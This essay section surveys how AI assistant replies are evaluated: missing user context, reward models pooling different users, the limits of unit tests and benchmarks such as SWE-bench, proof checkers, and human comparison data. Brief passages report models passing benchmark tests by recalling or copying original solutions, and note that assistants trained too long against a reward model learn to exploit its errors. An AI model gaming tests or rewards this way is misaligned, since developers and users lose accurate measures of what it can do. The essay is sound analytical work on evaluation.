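A conditional reply becomes harder to use as more facts matter. Malaviya and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions for 1,881 requests that needed more context, about nine per request. Someone making a first pumpkin pie, for example, might have dietary restrictions, a certain number of guests and limited time. Nine questions with two possible answers each give 512 combinations. A reply doesn't need 512 versions if each fact changes a separate part of the recipe, but the cook then has to assemble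 the right recipe from the parts. A conditional reply also works only for readers who know which condition applies to them. "If you have high blood pressure, drink less coffee" doesn't help someone who has never had their blood pressure measured.

An assistant with stored knowledge about the user can avoid both the question and the extra text. Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, adapted replies to how much the user knew about the subject of each request. In their main study, 40 students of chemistry, computer science and business sent 1,270 requests and reported their expertise each time. On a five-point scale, the students rated ordinary replies 3.71 on average and replies adapted to their reported expertise 4.36.

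Sixteen of the students returned for a follow-up with a newer model. They rated three replies to each of their earlier requests, giving an average of 3.59 to replies written without information about their expertise, 4.01 to replies that used their self-reported level, and 3.98 to replies that used a level predicted from their wording and typing. Both kinds of adapted reply scored significantly higher than the unadapted ones. The researchers found no significant difference between the two, but with 16 people they could easily have missed a small one.

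The benefit varied with the students' self-reported level. Replies that used this level raised ratings from 3.60 to 4.08 on requests where students called themselves novices, and from 3.52 to 4.28 where they called themselves experts, although there were only 25 expert requests. Ratings barely changed where they called themselves intermediate, from 3.66 to 3.67. An ordinary reply may already suit intermediate readers, which would put them in the group that the default reply serves in the 60/40 example.

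A stored profile can also go out of date. Park and colleagues found that students' assessments of their own expertise varied between subtopics and changed during a session, so a profile labelled "chemist" would have been wrong for many of a chemist's requests. Recording how people type adds other problems, because typing patterns can help identify a person, and a system that treats slow or uneven typing as a sign of ignorance may misjudge someone with a motor impairment or an unfamiliar keyboard.

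### Judging replies without the context

Raters usually know no more about the user than the assistant does. To judge two replies to "Is coffee good for you?", they must imagine who asked. Two raters may imagine different people and disagree without either making a mistake.

Malaviya and colleagues tested this by supplying the missing context. They turned their follow-up questions into short profiles by choosing one answer to each, such as "Yes" to "Do you have hypertension?" They then compared three arrangements, showing the context to neither the models writing the replies nor the evaluators, to the evaluators only, or to both. For each arrangement, three people judged 100 pairs of replies from each of three pairs of models, giving 2,700 ratings in total. Model judges rated replies to the full set of requests.

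Agreement among the human evaluators was 66–71% without context, rising to 71–75% when only the evaluators had context and 74–76% when the models had it too. Only one of the six increases was statistically significant, a rise of 8.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama 3.1 405B. For model judges, all six increases were significant and ranged from 2.7 to 10.9 points.

The human evaluators agreed less than the figures suggest, because the measure is the average share of evaluators who sided with the majority. Three people choosing at random between two replies would score 75% on average. These evaluators could also call a tie, which lowers the score expected from guessing, but their agreement without context was still not far from chance. Context raised agreement a little, but people still often preferred different replies.

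The rankings changed more. Without context, human evaluators preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, with the rest ties. When only the evaluators had the context, the split was almost the same, at 51% to 41%. When the models had it too, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%. Human preferences therefore reversed because the replies changed, which shows that GPT-4o made better use of the extra information. Model judges preferred Gemini by 53% to 39% without context, but favoured GPT-4o by 54% to 46% when only the judges had the context. The researchers suggest that model judges check each stated requirement and so magnify small differences, whereas people are more inclined to call a tie when both replies are good enough.

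When a model lacks context about the user, its reply may still suit some people better than others. Malaviya and colleagues had a model judge rate how well GPT-4o's default replies suited different kinds of user. The replies seemed to fit Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged people best. This finding is tentative, because human ratings of a sample agreed only weakly to moderately with the judge's, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.65. If it is right, the people in the 40% are not a random selection of users, and the same people may repeatedly get replies that suit them less well.

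### Pooling people who need different replies

Developers who accept the limit might still try to choose the reply with the highest average usefulness. But they usually learn from comparisons. A comparison records which reply someone preferred but not by how much, so combining comparisons from different people introduces a further error.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a reward model learns in this situation. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model does not receive, such as who made the comparison. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of replies equally likely to be compared, a standard reward model ranks replies by their Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate credit for each rival a voter places below it. A reply's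 Borda count is the average probability that it is preferred to another reply in the pool.

With only two replies, A and B, the one that wins more comparisons has the higher Borda count. Suppose that 60% of users value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone picks the reply that is worth more to them, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model ranks it first. But the average usefulness is

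- for A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60
- for B: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94

Training towards A therefore gives each member of the majority an extra 0.1 and leaves the minority with nothing. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from well-off families. Those users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students, so training on their comparisons teaches the assistant to leave it out. Most users then have a few lines less to read, but a poorer student who doesn't hear about the grant may be unable to afford college.

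More comparisons would not reveal the mistake. If the 60% group instead valued A at 1 and B at 0.1, and the 40% group valued A at 0 and B at 0.1, A would still win 60% of the comparisons. But its average would be 0.60 and B's 0.10, so A would be better. The two populations produce identical comparison data but need opposite rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average usefulness.

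They also find that the rankings do match if, roughly speaking, people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every reply, as with random lapses of attention. That condition fails when one reply matters enormously to a few people, as the grant does.

The example assumes that people always pick the reply they value more, even when the difference is slight. Real people are less consistent, which helps the reward model. In the standard model of noisy choice, a person picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is how much more they value A than B. The 60% would then pick A only 52% of the time, because they barely prefer it, and the 40% would pick it 27% of the time. A would win about 42% of all comparisons, so the reward model would correctly rank B first. If people noticed small differences much more reliably, A would again win most comparisons.

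*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how much usefulness this kind of training can lose. It defines distortion as the best achievable average usefulness divided by the average that training achieves. In the original example, that is 0.94/0.60, or about 1.6. The paper finds that much stronger guarantees are possible when people's choices are noisy than when they are perfectly consistent. But noise does not make a varied population equivalent to one typical person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that even if one type of model describes every individual's choices, the choices of the whole population may not fit any model of that type.

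Developers can look for signs that context is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of values for each reply instead of a single score. They tested the models on Anthropic's data, in which raters compared some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The replies accounted for 89% of the variation in predicted value in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two without labels. A wide range for a particular reply suggests that people judge it by different standards or need different things, but it doesn't show which standards or needs the current user has.

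### Inferring what people want from what they do

Perhaps the assistant could learn the context from users' behaviour. The suggestions people follow, the edits they make and the things they buy reveal a good deal about them. If a model could work out each user's goals from this behaviour, it would not need to ask or to pool different people's comparisons.

Behaviour reflects both what people want and how well they pursue it. Imagine that a man has booked four restaurants for his mother's birthdays, all near his flat and a long drive from hers, and that she enjoyed all four evenings. He may care mostly about his convenience. He may want to please her but not think to check the map. He may even want her to have a miserable evening and be bad at arranging one. An assistant should suggest a different restaurant in each case.

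Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents the goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour and includes the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). For any behaviour and any goals, some planner produces that behaviour from those goals, because a planner can be defined to produce π whatever the goals are. More observation can't rule out any of these pairs of goals and planner, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

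When there are many possible explanations, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One very short explanation is that the man is perfectly rational and his only goal is to do exactly what he does. Another reverses the true explanation, so that he has the opposite goals and always pursues them in the worst possible way. This predicts the same behaviour, and its program needs only two more minus signs than the true explanation's. The explanation most people would find reasonable is probably longer than the first, because it has to include a detailed account of human error.

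The last step is weaker than the rest because Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, supported by the variety of human biases and the failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple theory of them. The result also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, a notion nobody has defined satisfactorily. But the reversed explanation is a problem by itself, since simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer a person's real goals to their opposite.

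People nevertheless infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree. For example, nobody who knows the man would seriously think he wants to ruin his mother's birthday. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They hope that with "some minimal assumptions" of this kind, an observer could learn the rest from enough data.

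How well this works depends on how accurate the assumptions are. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and tried to infer their goals, sometimes by assuming the correct bias and sometimes by making the usual assumption that people are roughly rational with some random error. Using the wrong assumption harmed the inferences far more than the biases themselves did. For example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead may take a small nearby reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. An observer who assumes they saw both will conclude that they didn't want the larger one.

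*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can, in the worst case, produce a large error in the inferred goals. But it also identifies conditions under which the error in the goals is at most proportional to the error in the model, and in its experiments the inferred goals became more accurate as the model improved. So modest assumptions may be enough in practice, provided someone can check them against what people want.

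Park and colleagues' system for predicting expertise had such a check. It received ten earlier requests from the same student, each labelled with the level the student had reported, and its predictions were off by an average of 0.40 on the five-point scale. Using the wording alone gave an error of 0.49, so the typing data improved the prediction only slightly. The predictions were worse when the ten examples came from other students. The system could infer what a student knew mainly because that student had already reported their level for ten earlier requests.

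## What automatic checks can and cannot score

Park and colleagues could measure their prediction error by subtraction because the students had already reported their own levels of expertise. An automatic check is a fixed procedure like this one that scores an output without a judge. It needs a specification and a way to tell whether an output meets it. Software engineers have long argued about programs that lack one or the other, and much of what they concluded also applies to assistants.

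### Correct programs that nobody wants

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wanted programmers to prove that their programs were correct instead of testing them. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), he wrote that a program by itself is "no more than half a conjecture". The other half is the specification, and the programmer's task is to prove that the program meets it. He proposed teaching first-year students a programming language that no computer on campus could run, so that they wouldn't be tempted to test their programs.

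Dijkstra, Parnas and colleagues (1989) debated this proposal in *Teaching Computing Science*. Terry Winograd, an early AI researcher, objected that it "presupposes that someone else has done all the hard work" of writing a suitable specification. He tried to imagine one for the drawing program on his computer. Among many other things, it would have to define what happens when someone drawing a rectangle drags the cursor outside the window. A proof can confirm that the program follows the designer's rule, but not that users will like that rule.

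Even Dijkstra, a determined advocate of formal proof, did not expect it to show that a program was worth having. In his reply, he distinguished the "correctness problem", how to design something that meets the specification, from the "pleasantness problem", whether something that meets the specification is what we would like to have. He recommended symbol manipulation for correctness, and psychology and experimentation for pleasantness.

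Automatic checks deal with correctness in Dijkstra's sense. Pleasantness is hardly a problem when someone wants ten thousand numbers in ascending order, because nearly everyone who asks for that wants the same thing, but it is most of the problem with the mother's birthday party.

*Letter to the Editor* (1979) draws on its writer's ten years of work on statistical and economic software. The writer could not recall a single case in which a proof of correctness would have been useful. The errors were mainly mistakes in the program and mistakes in the specification. This is only one person's recollection, but proofs would not have caught a mistaken specification, because they only show that a program meets the specification it was given.

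Meir Lehman thought that the meaning of "correct" depends on the kind of program, according to a blog post that summarizes his 1980 paper *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* and shares its title. An S-program's specification defines the problem completely, and meeting it is all that matters. A P-program solves a real-world problem that the specification only approximates, so if the results are poor, someone has to change the program even if it meets the specification. An E-program automates a human or social activity and becomes part of the world it models. Lehman wrote that an E-program may be "formally correct but useless", or may violate its specification and still satisfy its users.

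An assistant is an E-program by this classification. Its answers can change the facts they depend on. For instance, if it tells enough travellers to leave for the airport at 6:10, the road will be busier then.

Lehman also claimed that a developer can always divide a P- or E-program until every part is an S-program. If so, a developer could at least test the assistant's arithmetic automatically. But correct parts don't guarantee a useful answer. The reply that recommended leaving at 7:15 added fifty minutes correctly but still made the traveller miss the deadline for suitcases.

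Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* considers a different difficulty. Testers use the word "oracle" for any method of deciding whether an output is correct. Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if the oracle is too difficult to use in practice. Such programs are fairly common, because people often write a program to find out something they don't know. An engineer who simulates the strain on a bridge in a storm may have exact equations but be unable to solve them by hand to check the result. One remedy is to have someone else write a second program independently and compare the two outputs. Agreement gives some reassurance, but both programs may contain the same mistake.

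Many requests to assistants resemble the bridge simulation. Someone who asks which of two jobs they will still enjoy in five years may know exactly what they mean by "enjoy", but nobody can check the answer before that person has to choose.

### Comparing an answer with a key

The simplest check is exact match. A program compares the reply with an answer key character by character, ignoring capitalization, and returns 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose the question is when an event took place, and the key is "December 20". The reply "december 20" passes, but "20 December" and "It was on December 20" fail, although any person would accept them.

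A harder case is the reply "December" when the answer key says "December 20". *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) told the people grading models' answers to quiz questions to mark this reply incorrect, but to accept "December 20, in Paris" as long as the extra information was not wrong. This is a sensible convention for a quiz, and the guidelines asked people to grade like a teacher marking an exam. But "December" would be an adequate answer for someone who only wants to know which month to take off work.

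Three human graders using the guidelines agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average. Exact match agreed with human judgement 26 percentage points less often. A looser check, which passes any reply that contains the key, came closer to the human grades, but it would wrongly accept "It was December 21, not December 20" when the key is December 20.

Even so, the looser check ranked the nine models in the study almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.99, where 1 means the same order. A check can score many individual answers wrongly and still show which model is better if its mistakes affect all the models in much the same way. It can therefore help a developer choose between two versions of an assistant, but it doesn't help a user who needs to know whether a particular answer is right.

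For longer replies, researchers used to measure how many words a reply shares with a reference reply written by a person. Suppose the reference is "You should not take these tablets with alcohol." A simple overlap score is the share of the reply's words that also appear in the reference:

- "You should take these tablets with alcohol" has seven words, all of them in the reference, and scores 100%.
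- "Avoid drinking while you're on this medicine" also has seven words, none of them in the reference, and scores 0%.

The best-known overlap scores also count matching sequences of words, but that doesn't solve the problem here, because the dangerous reply shares five consecutive words with the reference. Researchers designed these scores for translation and summarization, where the source text limits what a good output can look like. Two competent translations of a sentence usually share many words, whereas two good replies to "What shall we do tonight?" may share none.

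*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared overlap scores with people's ratings of replies in dialogue. It found only a very weak correlation for Twitter conversations and none for technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. The result is ten years old and concerns systems much weaker than today's assistants. But better replies would not make the score more reliable, because an assistant that can phrase a good answer in more ways can also differ from the reference in more ways.

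### Testing what a program does

A reference text is also a poor specification for code, because two programs can do the same job without sharing a line. A unit test therefore runs the program and checks the result. For a function that splits a restaurant bill equally, one test might check that £90 split among three people gives £30 each, and another that £100 split among four gives £25 each.

Dijkstra pointed out that testing can show that a program has errors, but never that it has none. A function that divides and rounds to the nearest penny passes both tests, yet with £100 and three people it returns £33.33, which leaves the table a penny short. The programmer could add a third test, but would first have to decide who pays the extra penny. A function that only stores the answers £30 and £25 would also pass the original two tests.

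Researchers use the same method to measure how well AI models write code. SWE-bench Verified, for several years the most prominent of these measurements, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the model receives a project's code and a description of something that needs fixing, then investigates and edits the code. A grading program then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests failed before a human developer fixed the problem and passed afterwards. Others passed before and after, and check that the model's edits haven't broken anything else. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

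### Training on what a check can score

Developers also use automatic checks to train models, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Take a mathematics problem whose answer is 42. The model writes sixteen solutions, and a program compares the final number in each with 42, giving a score of 1 or 0. Suppose four solutions are right, so that the average score is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the program subtracts this average from each score:

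- for each of the 4 right solutions: 1 − 0.25 = 0.75
- for each of the 12 wrong solutions: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions with positive values and less likely to write those with negative ones. If all sixteen solutions are right, or all are wrong, every value is zero and that problem doesn't change the model. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves only some of the time. For programming, they check solutions with unit tests instead of comparing them with the number 42.

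This has advantages over training on human judgements, because the program can score millions of solutions consistently and a confident tone doesn't affect the result. But it checks only the final number, so a muddled solution that happens to end in 42 receives the same 0.75 as a clear one. Training may still make explanations clearer if clarity helps the model reach the right number, but the score doesn't reward clarity directly.

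METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, reasoned in its *Research Update* of August 2025 that models trained this way would probably do better on work that a program can score than on other work. If so, automatic scores would overestimate how useful the models are. METR ran two studies to test this.

### Code that passes its tests

For the first study, METR took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks came from its earlier trial with experienced developers, and had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task. An agent is a model that can act by itself, such as by editing files and running commands. METR then ran tests the agent had not seen, which the human developers had written for their own solutions.

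The agent's code passed all the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then reviewed attempts at 15 of the tasks by hand and judged that the project could not accept any of them without substantial further work, including the four that had passed every test. One of the four did not implement the core of the task correctly. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting problems, and two had other weaknesses, such as code that was hard to read or maintain.

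METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the passing code acceptable, about a third of the time the whole task had taken the original developers, so the agent's code was still useful. But METR found no major differences between code that passed the tests and code that failed, apart from failures in the core of the task, which the tests mostly caught. This suggests the test results carried little information about the other problems.

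Four passing attempts is a small sample, and METR's researchers reviewed the code themselves instead of asking the people who ran the projects. They note that both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, and that the agent was basic. Clearer instructions might have prevented many of the failures. Someone who wants a script for one afternoon may not care about documentation, and the tests would have been a better guide for that person.

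METR's second study, published in March 2026, dealt with some of these weaknesses. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had originally written to fix the same kinds of problem, and METR did not tell them which changes came from people.

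The human-written changes were a baseline, since the projects had already accepted all of them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them in the study. Their verdicts still have some value, because they judged these changes to be about 90% of the way to acceptable on average and seem to have differed only over the last details. To allow for this disagreement, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

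After this adjustment, METR concluded that maintainers would not accept roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests. The models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. The results were very similar when METR counted a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to acceptable, so minor objections can't explain most of the gap.

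Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not solve the problem, even though every test had passed. So the tests missed some incorrect code as well as matters of taste. The mix of reasons for rejection also varied by model, and GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The models had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas a human developer normally revises a change after review. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic tools and might have recognized some of the old human changes. On the other hand, METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the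 study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so current models may well do better.

If they do, the tests can't show it. The tests gave the same score to changes that maintainers would accept and changes they would reject, and somebody had to read the code to tell them apart.

### Tests that reject correct work

The tests in SWE-bench Verified also have the opposite flaw. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. These faults made the problems extremely difficult or impossible for even a very capable person to solve.

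The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one example, a tool that draws diagrams of programs was ignoring some information about the programs' data types. The human developer who fixed it wrote a new function named `get_annotation`. The tests load that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the problem description. A model can fix the diagrams correctly but still fail if it gives its function a different name, because the tests crash before checking any diagram.

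In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests covered work that the description did not request. In one of them, a developer on a mathematics project had fixed three faults at once. The description mentions only one of these faults, but the tests check all three, so a model that does exactly what the description says will fail.

OpenAI chose problems that were difficult for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty problems, about 16% of the 500, and that share would be higher if any problems outside the audit were faulty too. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The faults remained even though 93 software developers had helped review the benchmark before its release, with three people independently checking each problem for them.

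The second METR study found much less of this. Its maintainers reviewed 31 AI-written changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a good solution, while METR counted problems where they had done so, and most code that fails an unfair test may be wrong anyway. OpenAI also concentrated on problems that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect more unfair tests. As models improve, ordinary failures become rarer, so faulty tests cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

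An unfair test can also reward memory instead of programming skill, because a model that remembers the original solution can pass where a better programmer would fail. The problems come from public projects, and OpenAI found that every model it examined could reproduce details of some original fixes or descriptions from memory. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly request. The model's written reasoning mentioned this setting and the software version that introduced it.

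OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. A few months later, OpenAI's audit *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. AI agents under human supervision had counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers in a separate review had counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

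The tests could also accept bad work. Some covered so little of the task that incomplete solutions could pass, and the engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, at least 10% of all the tasks must have been both broken and passed. Models could have passed broken tasks by writing incomplete solutions that the tests failed to catch, guessing an unstated requirement, or finding the original answer.

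According to OpenAI, developers write tests to confirm one specific change, not to define what every acceptable solution must do. This works well within a project, because the person who writes the test usually knows the solution and can discuss it with colleagues. But the benchmark used the same tests as a general specification.

### Mathematics and proof checkers

Automatic checks can do the most in mathematics, because a proof can cover infinitely many cases at once. *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* gives the example of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares removed, leaving 62 squares. 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cannot cover this board. Each domino covers one white square and one black square, but the missing corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. This argument makes it unnecessary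 to try every arrangement, which would take an extremely long time. It also applies to any rectangle whose sides have even length, and there are infinitely many of those, so trial could never settle them all.

Proofs can contain errors, and a proof checker, such as the program Lean, is designed to find them. A mathematician or a model writes the statement and its proof in a formal language. The checker then goes through the proof and confirms that each step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier step by one of a fixed set of rules. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one could write:

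1. a = 2m and b = 2n, because both numbers are even.
2. a + b = 2m + 2n, by substitution.
3. 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), by taking out the common factor.
4. So a + b is even, because it is twice a whole number.

If the third line had 2(m − n) on the right, the checker would reject it. The checker follows the same procedure for a ten-thousand-line proof that no person has read.

Even very difficult work can have an automatic check. Finding a proof can take centuries, and no algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists, but checking a finished formal proof is routine. The problems with unit tests don't seem to arise either, because the proof covers every case and the checker accepts any valid proof, whichever approach the author chose. A developer who trains a model on the checker's results has little reason to worry that persuasive writing will earn a reward.

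A proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Somebody still has to confirm that the statement matches what they meant. If a programmer wants a sorting function but formally requires only that its output be in ascending order, the checker will accept a proof for a function that always returns an empty list.

Similar slips can happen in pure mathematics. The twin prime conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on for well over a century, states that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Someone might formalize it as "for every number N, there are primes p and q greater than N that differ by at most 2". It's easy to miss that this allows p and q to be the same number. Euclid proved that there is always a prime greater than N, so one can choose that prime for both p and q, and they will differ by 0. The checker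 would correctly accept this short proof, even though it shows nothing about twin primes.

This still requires human judgement, but much less than before. A mathematician can read a one-line statement and the definitions behind it far more quickly than a ten-thousand-line proof. A second program could help by translating the statement back into ordinary English or by searching for trivial proofs like the one above. But the person who posed the question has to decide whether the translation matches what they meant, because what they meant isn't recorded in any file that a program could check.

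Most requests to an assistant have no short formal statement to read. A family planning a party would first have to define a good evening, without the kind of definitions that mathematicians have refined for generations. Even in mathematics, a user may want something other than a valid proof. A fourteen-year-old who asks why there are infinitely many primes might not be able to read the first line of a formal proof that Lean accepts.

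## Human comparisons as a stand-in for a definition

A fourteen-year-old who can't read a formal proof can still say which of two explanations of prime numbers she understood better. Where no automatic check exists, developers collect many comparisons like hers and train assistants on them.

### From choices to scores

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) outlines the usual procedure, which OpenAI used for its model InstructGPT in 2022. People write examples of good replies, and a language model learns to imitate them. The model then writes several replies to the same request, and raters choose between them. The developer trains a reward model to predict these choices. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This last step works much like training on mathematics problems,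 except that the reward model's score replaces the check that an answer matches the number 42.

To turn these choices into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has the same form as the earlier formula for noisy choices. It gives replies a and b the scores r_a and r_b, and the probability that a rater picks a is

P(a beats b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

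Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Suppose a hundred raters compare two plans for the mother's birthday, and 73 of them prefer plan a. During fitting, each vote for plan a widens the gap between the scores and each vote for plan b narrows it, and less expected votes move it more. When the gap is 1, a vote for plan a counts for 1 − 0.73 = 0.27 and a vote for plan b counts for 0.73. The votes for plan a widen the gap by 73 × 0.27 = 19.7 and those for plan b narrow it by 27 × 0.73 = 19.7, so it stays at 1. In practice, a reward model is rarely trained on a hundred comparisons of the same pair, so it has to learn what winning replies have in common.

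This formula uses only the difference between two replies' scores. Adding 5 to both scores changes no prediction, so a score shows how a reply is likely to fare against another, but not whether it is good. The formula also can't represent preferences that go in a circle. If 60% of raters prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c and 60% prefer c to a, the best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts 50% for each comparison.

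Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), called the reward model "just a vibe check" and warned that an assistant trained against it for too long learns to exploit its mistakes.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

Comparing two birthday plans is easier than writing a rule for what makes a good one, because a rater only has to notice the problems in those two plans, not anticipate every problem a plan could have. Comparing is also easier than scoring, because a rater who gives marks out of ten has to decide what a 6 means and apply it consistently. A strict rater might give two plans 4 and 5 where a lenient one gives 7 and 8, but both prefer the second plan, and a comparison records only that preference.

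A comparison between two replies can't record that both are bad. If one reply tells the traveller to leave at 7:15 and the other says that it depends on traffic, the rater has to pick one or call a tie, even though neither would help the traveller get their suitcase onto the plane.

Comparisons can also take more work, because n replies make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four replies make six pairs, and ten make 45. For this reason, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had raters score each reply separately in *HELPSTEER*. Kilcher and colleagues instead asked people to rank all the replies to a message at once, which compares every pair after a single reading.

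Rankings by different people then have to be merged. Kilcher and colleagues used a voting method called ranked pairs, which accepts the strongest majority preferences first and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. If two people rank the replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, the method first accepts that A and B both beat C, since all three people agree. It then accepts that A beats B, by two votes to one. The merged ranking is A, B, C, which doesn't record the third person's disagreement.

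### What the label leaves out

The label "a beat b" doesn't show what instructions the rater followed. Kilcher and colleagues published the full instructions for OpenAssistant, a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and judged conversations to train an open assistant. Raters were to read every reply, put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, and ignore length and their own beliefs. They were also to mark a reply down if it lacked adequate warnings, was hard to read, or buried the answer in superfluous detail. They were to rank a reply that admitted not knowing the answer below a correct reply and above an incorrect one.

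These instructions are reasonable, but they settle some questions about usefulness before any rater sees a reply. On subjects such as medicine and law, for example, the guidelines call for the assistant to tell users not to act without a professional's opinion. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might prefer a reply that leaves out this warning and explains how to answer the landlord's letter. A rater who follows the guidelines will penalize that reply, and the reward model will learn the penalty as if it were a preference. Anthropic avoided this by letting its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" for themselves, but then each label depends on an interpretation that nobody wrote down.

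The label also doesn't show whose request it was. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote the requests, a lottery selected some of them, and any volunteer could do the ranking, which was a separate task. For Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer dataset, the contractor Scale AI wrote about half of the 10,459 requests and the researchers generated the rest from templates, so probably nobody was waiting for an answer to any of them.

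Raters' tastes can influence which requests get labels. Wang and colleagues noticed that models trained on OpenAssistant's data did poorly at tasks such as summarizing and rewriting. They suggest that volunteers found these tasks less appealing because they require reading a long text first. A small number of enthusiasts contributed a large share of OpenAssistant's data, and the people who answered its survey were overwhelmingly male.

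Finally, the label is the same whether a person spends ten seconds or ten minutes choosing. Reading two 400-word replies takes more than three minutes at 240 words a minute, and checking their facts takes longer. OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers to research a reply's accuracy when rating it on its own, but the ranking instructions didn't mention research.

### How closely helpfulness follows correctness

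HelpSteer's raters scored both helpfulness and correctness, so the two can be compared. About 200 people in the United States took a training course and a test, then scored each reply from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. After quality checks, Wang and colleagues kept 37,120 rated replies.

Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly. The correlation with helpfulness was 0.63 for coherence, but only 0.26 for verbosity and 0.24 for complexity. Squaring 0.85 shows that correctness alone accounts for about 72% of the variation in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues report that all four qualities together account for 73%, so the other three add almost nothing once correctness is known. The remaining 27% could come from inconsistent scoring or from aspects of helpfulness that the four qualities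 don't cover.

This is compatible with the earlier examples of true replies that help nobody, because Wang and colleagues define "correctness" in HelpSteer as including all pertinent facts without errors. The reply that recommended leaving at 7:15 left out the bag-drop deadline, so it would lose marks for correctness as well as helpfulness. Raters have to decide which facts are pertinent, and that is partly a judgement of usefulness.

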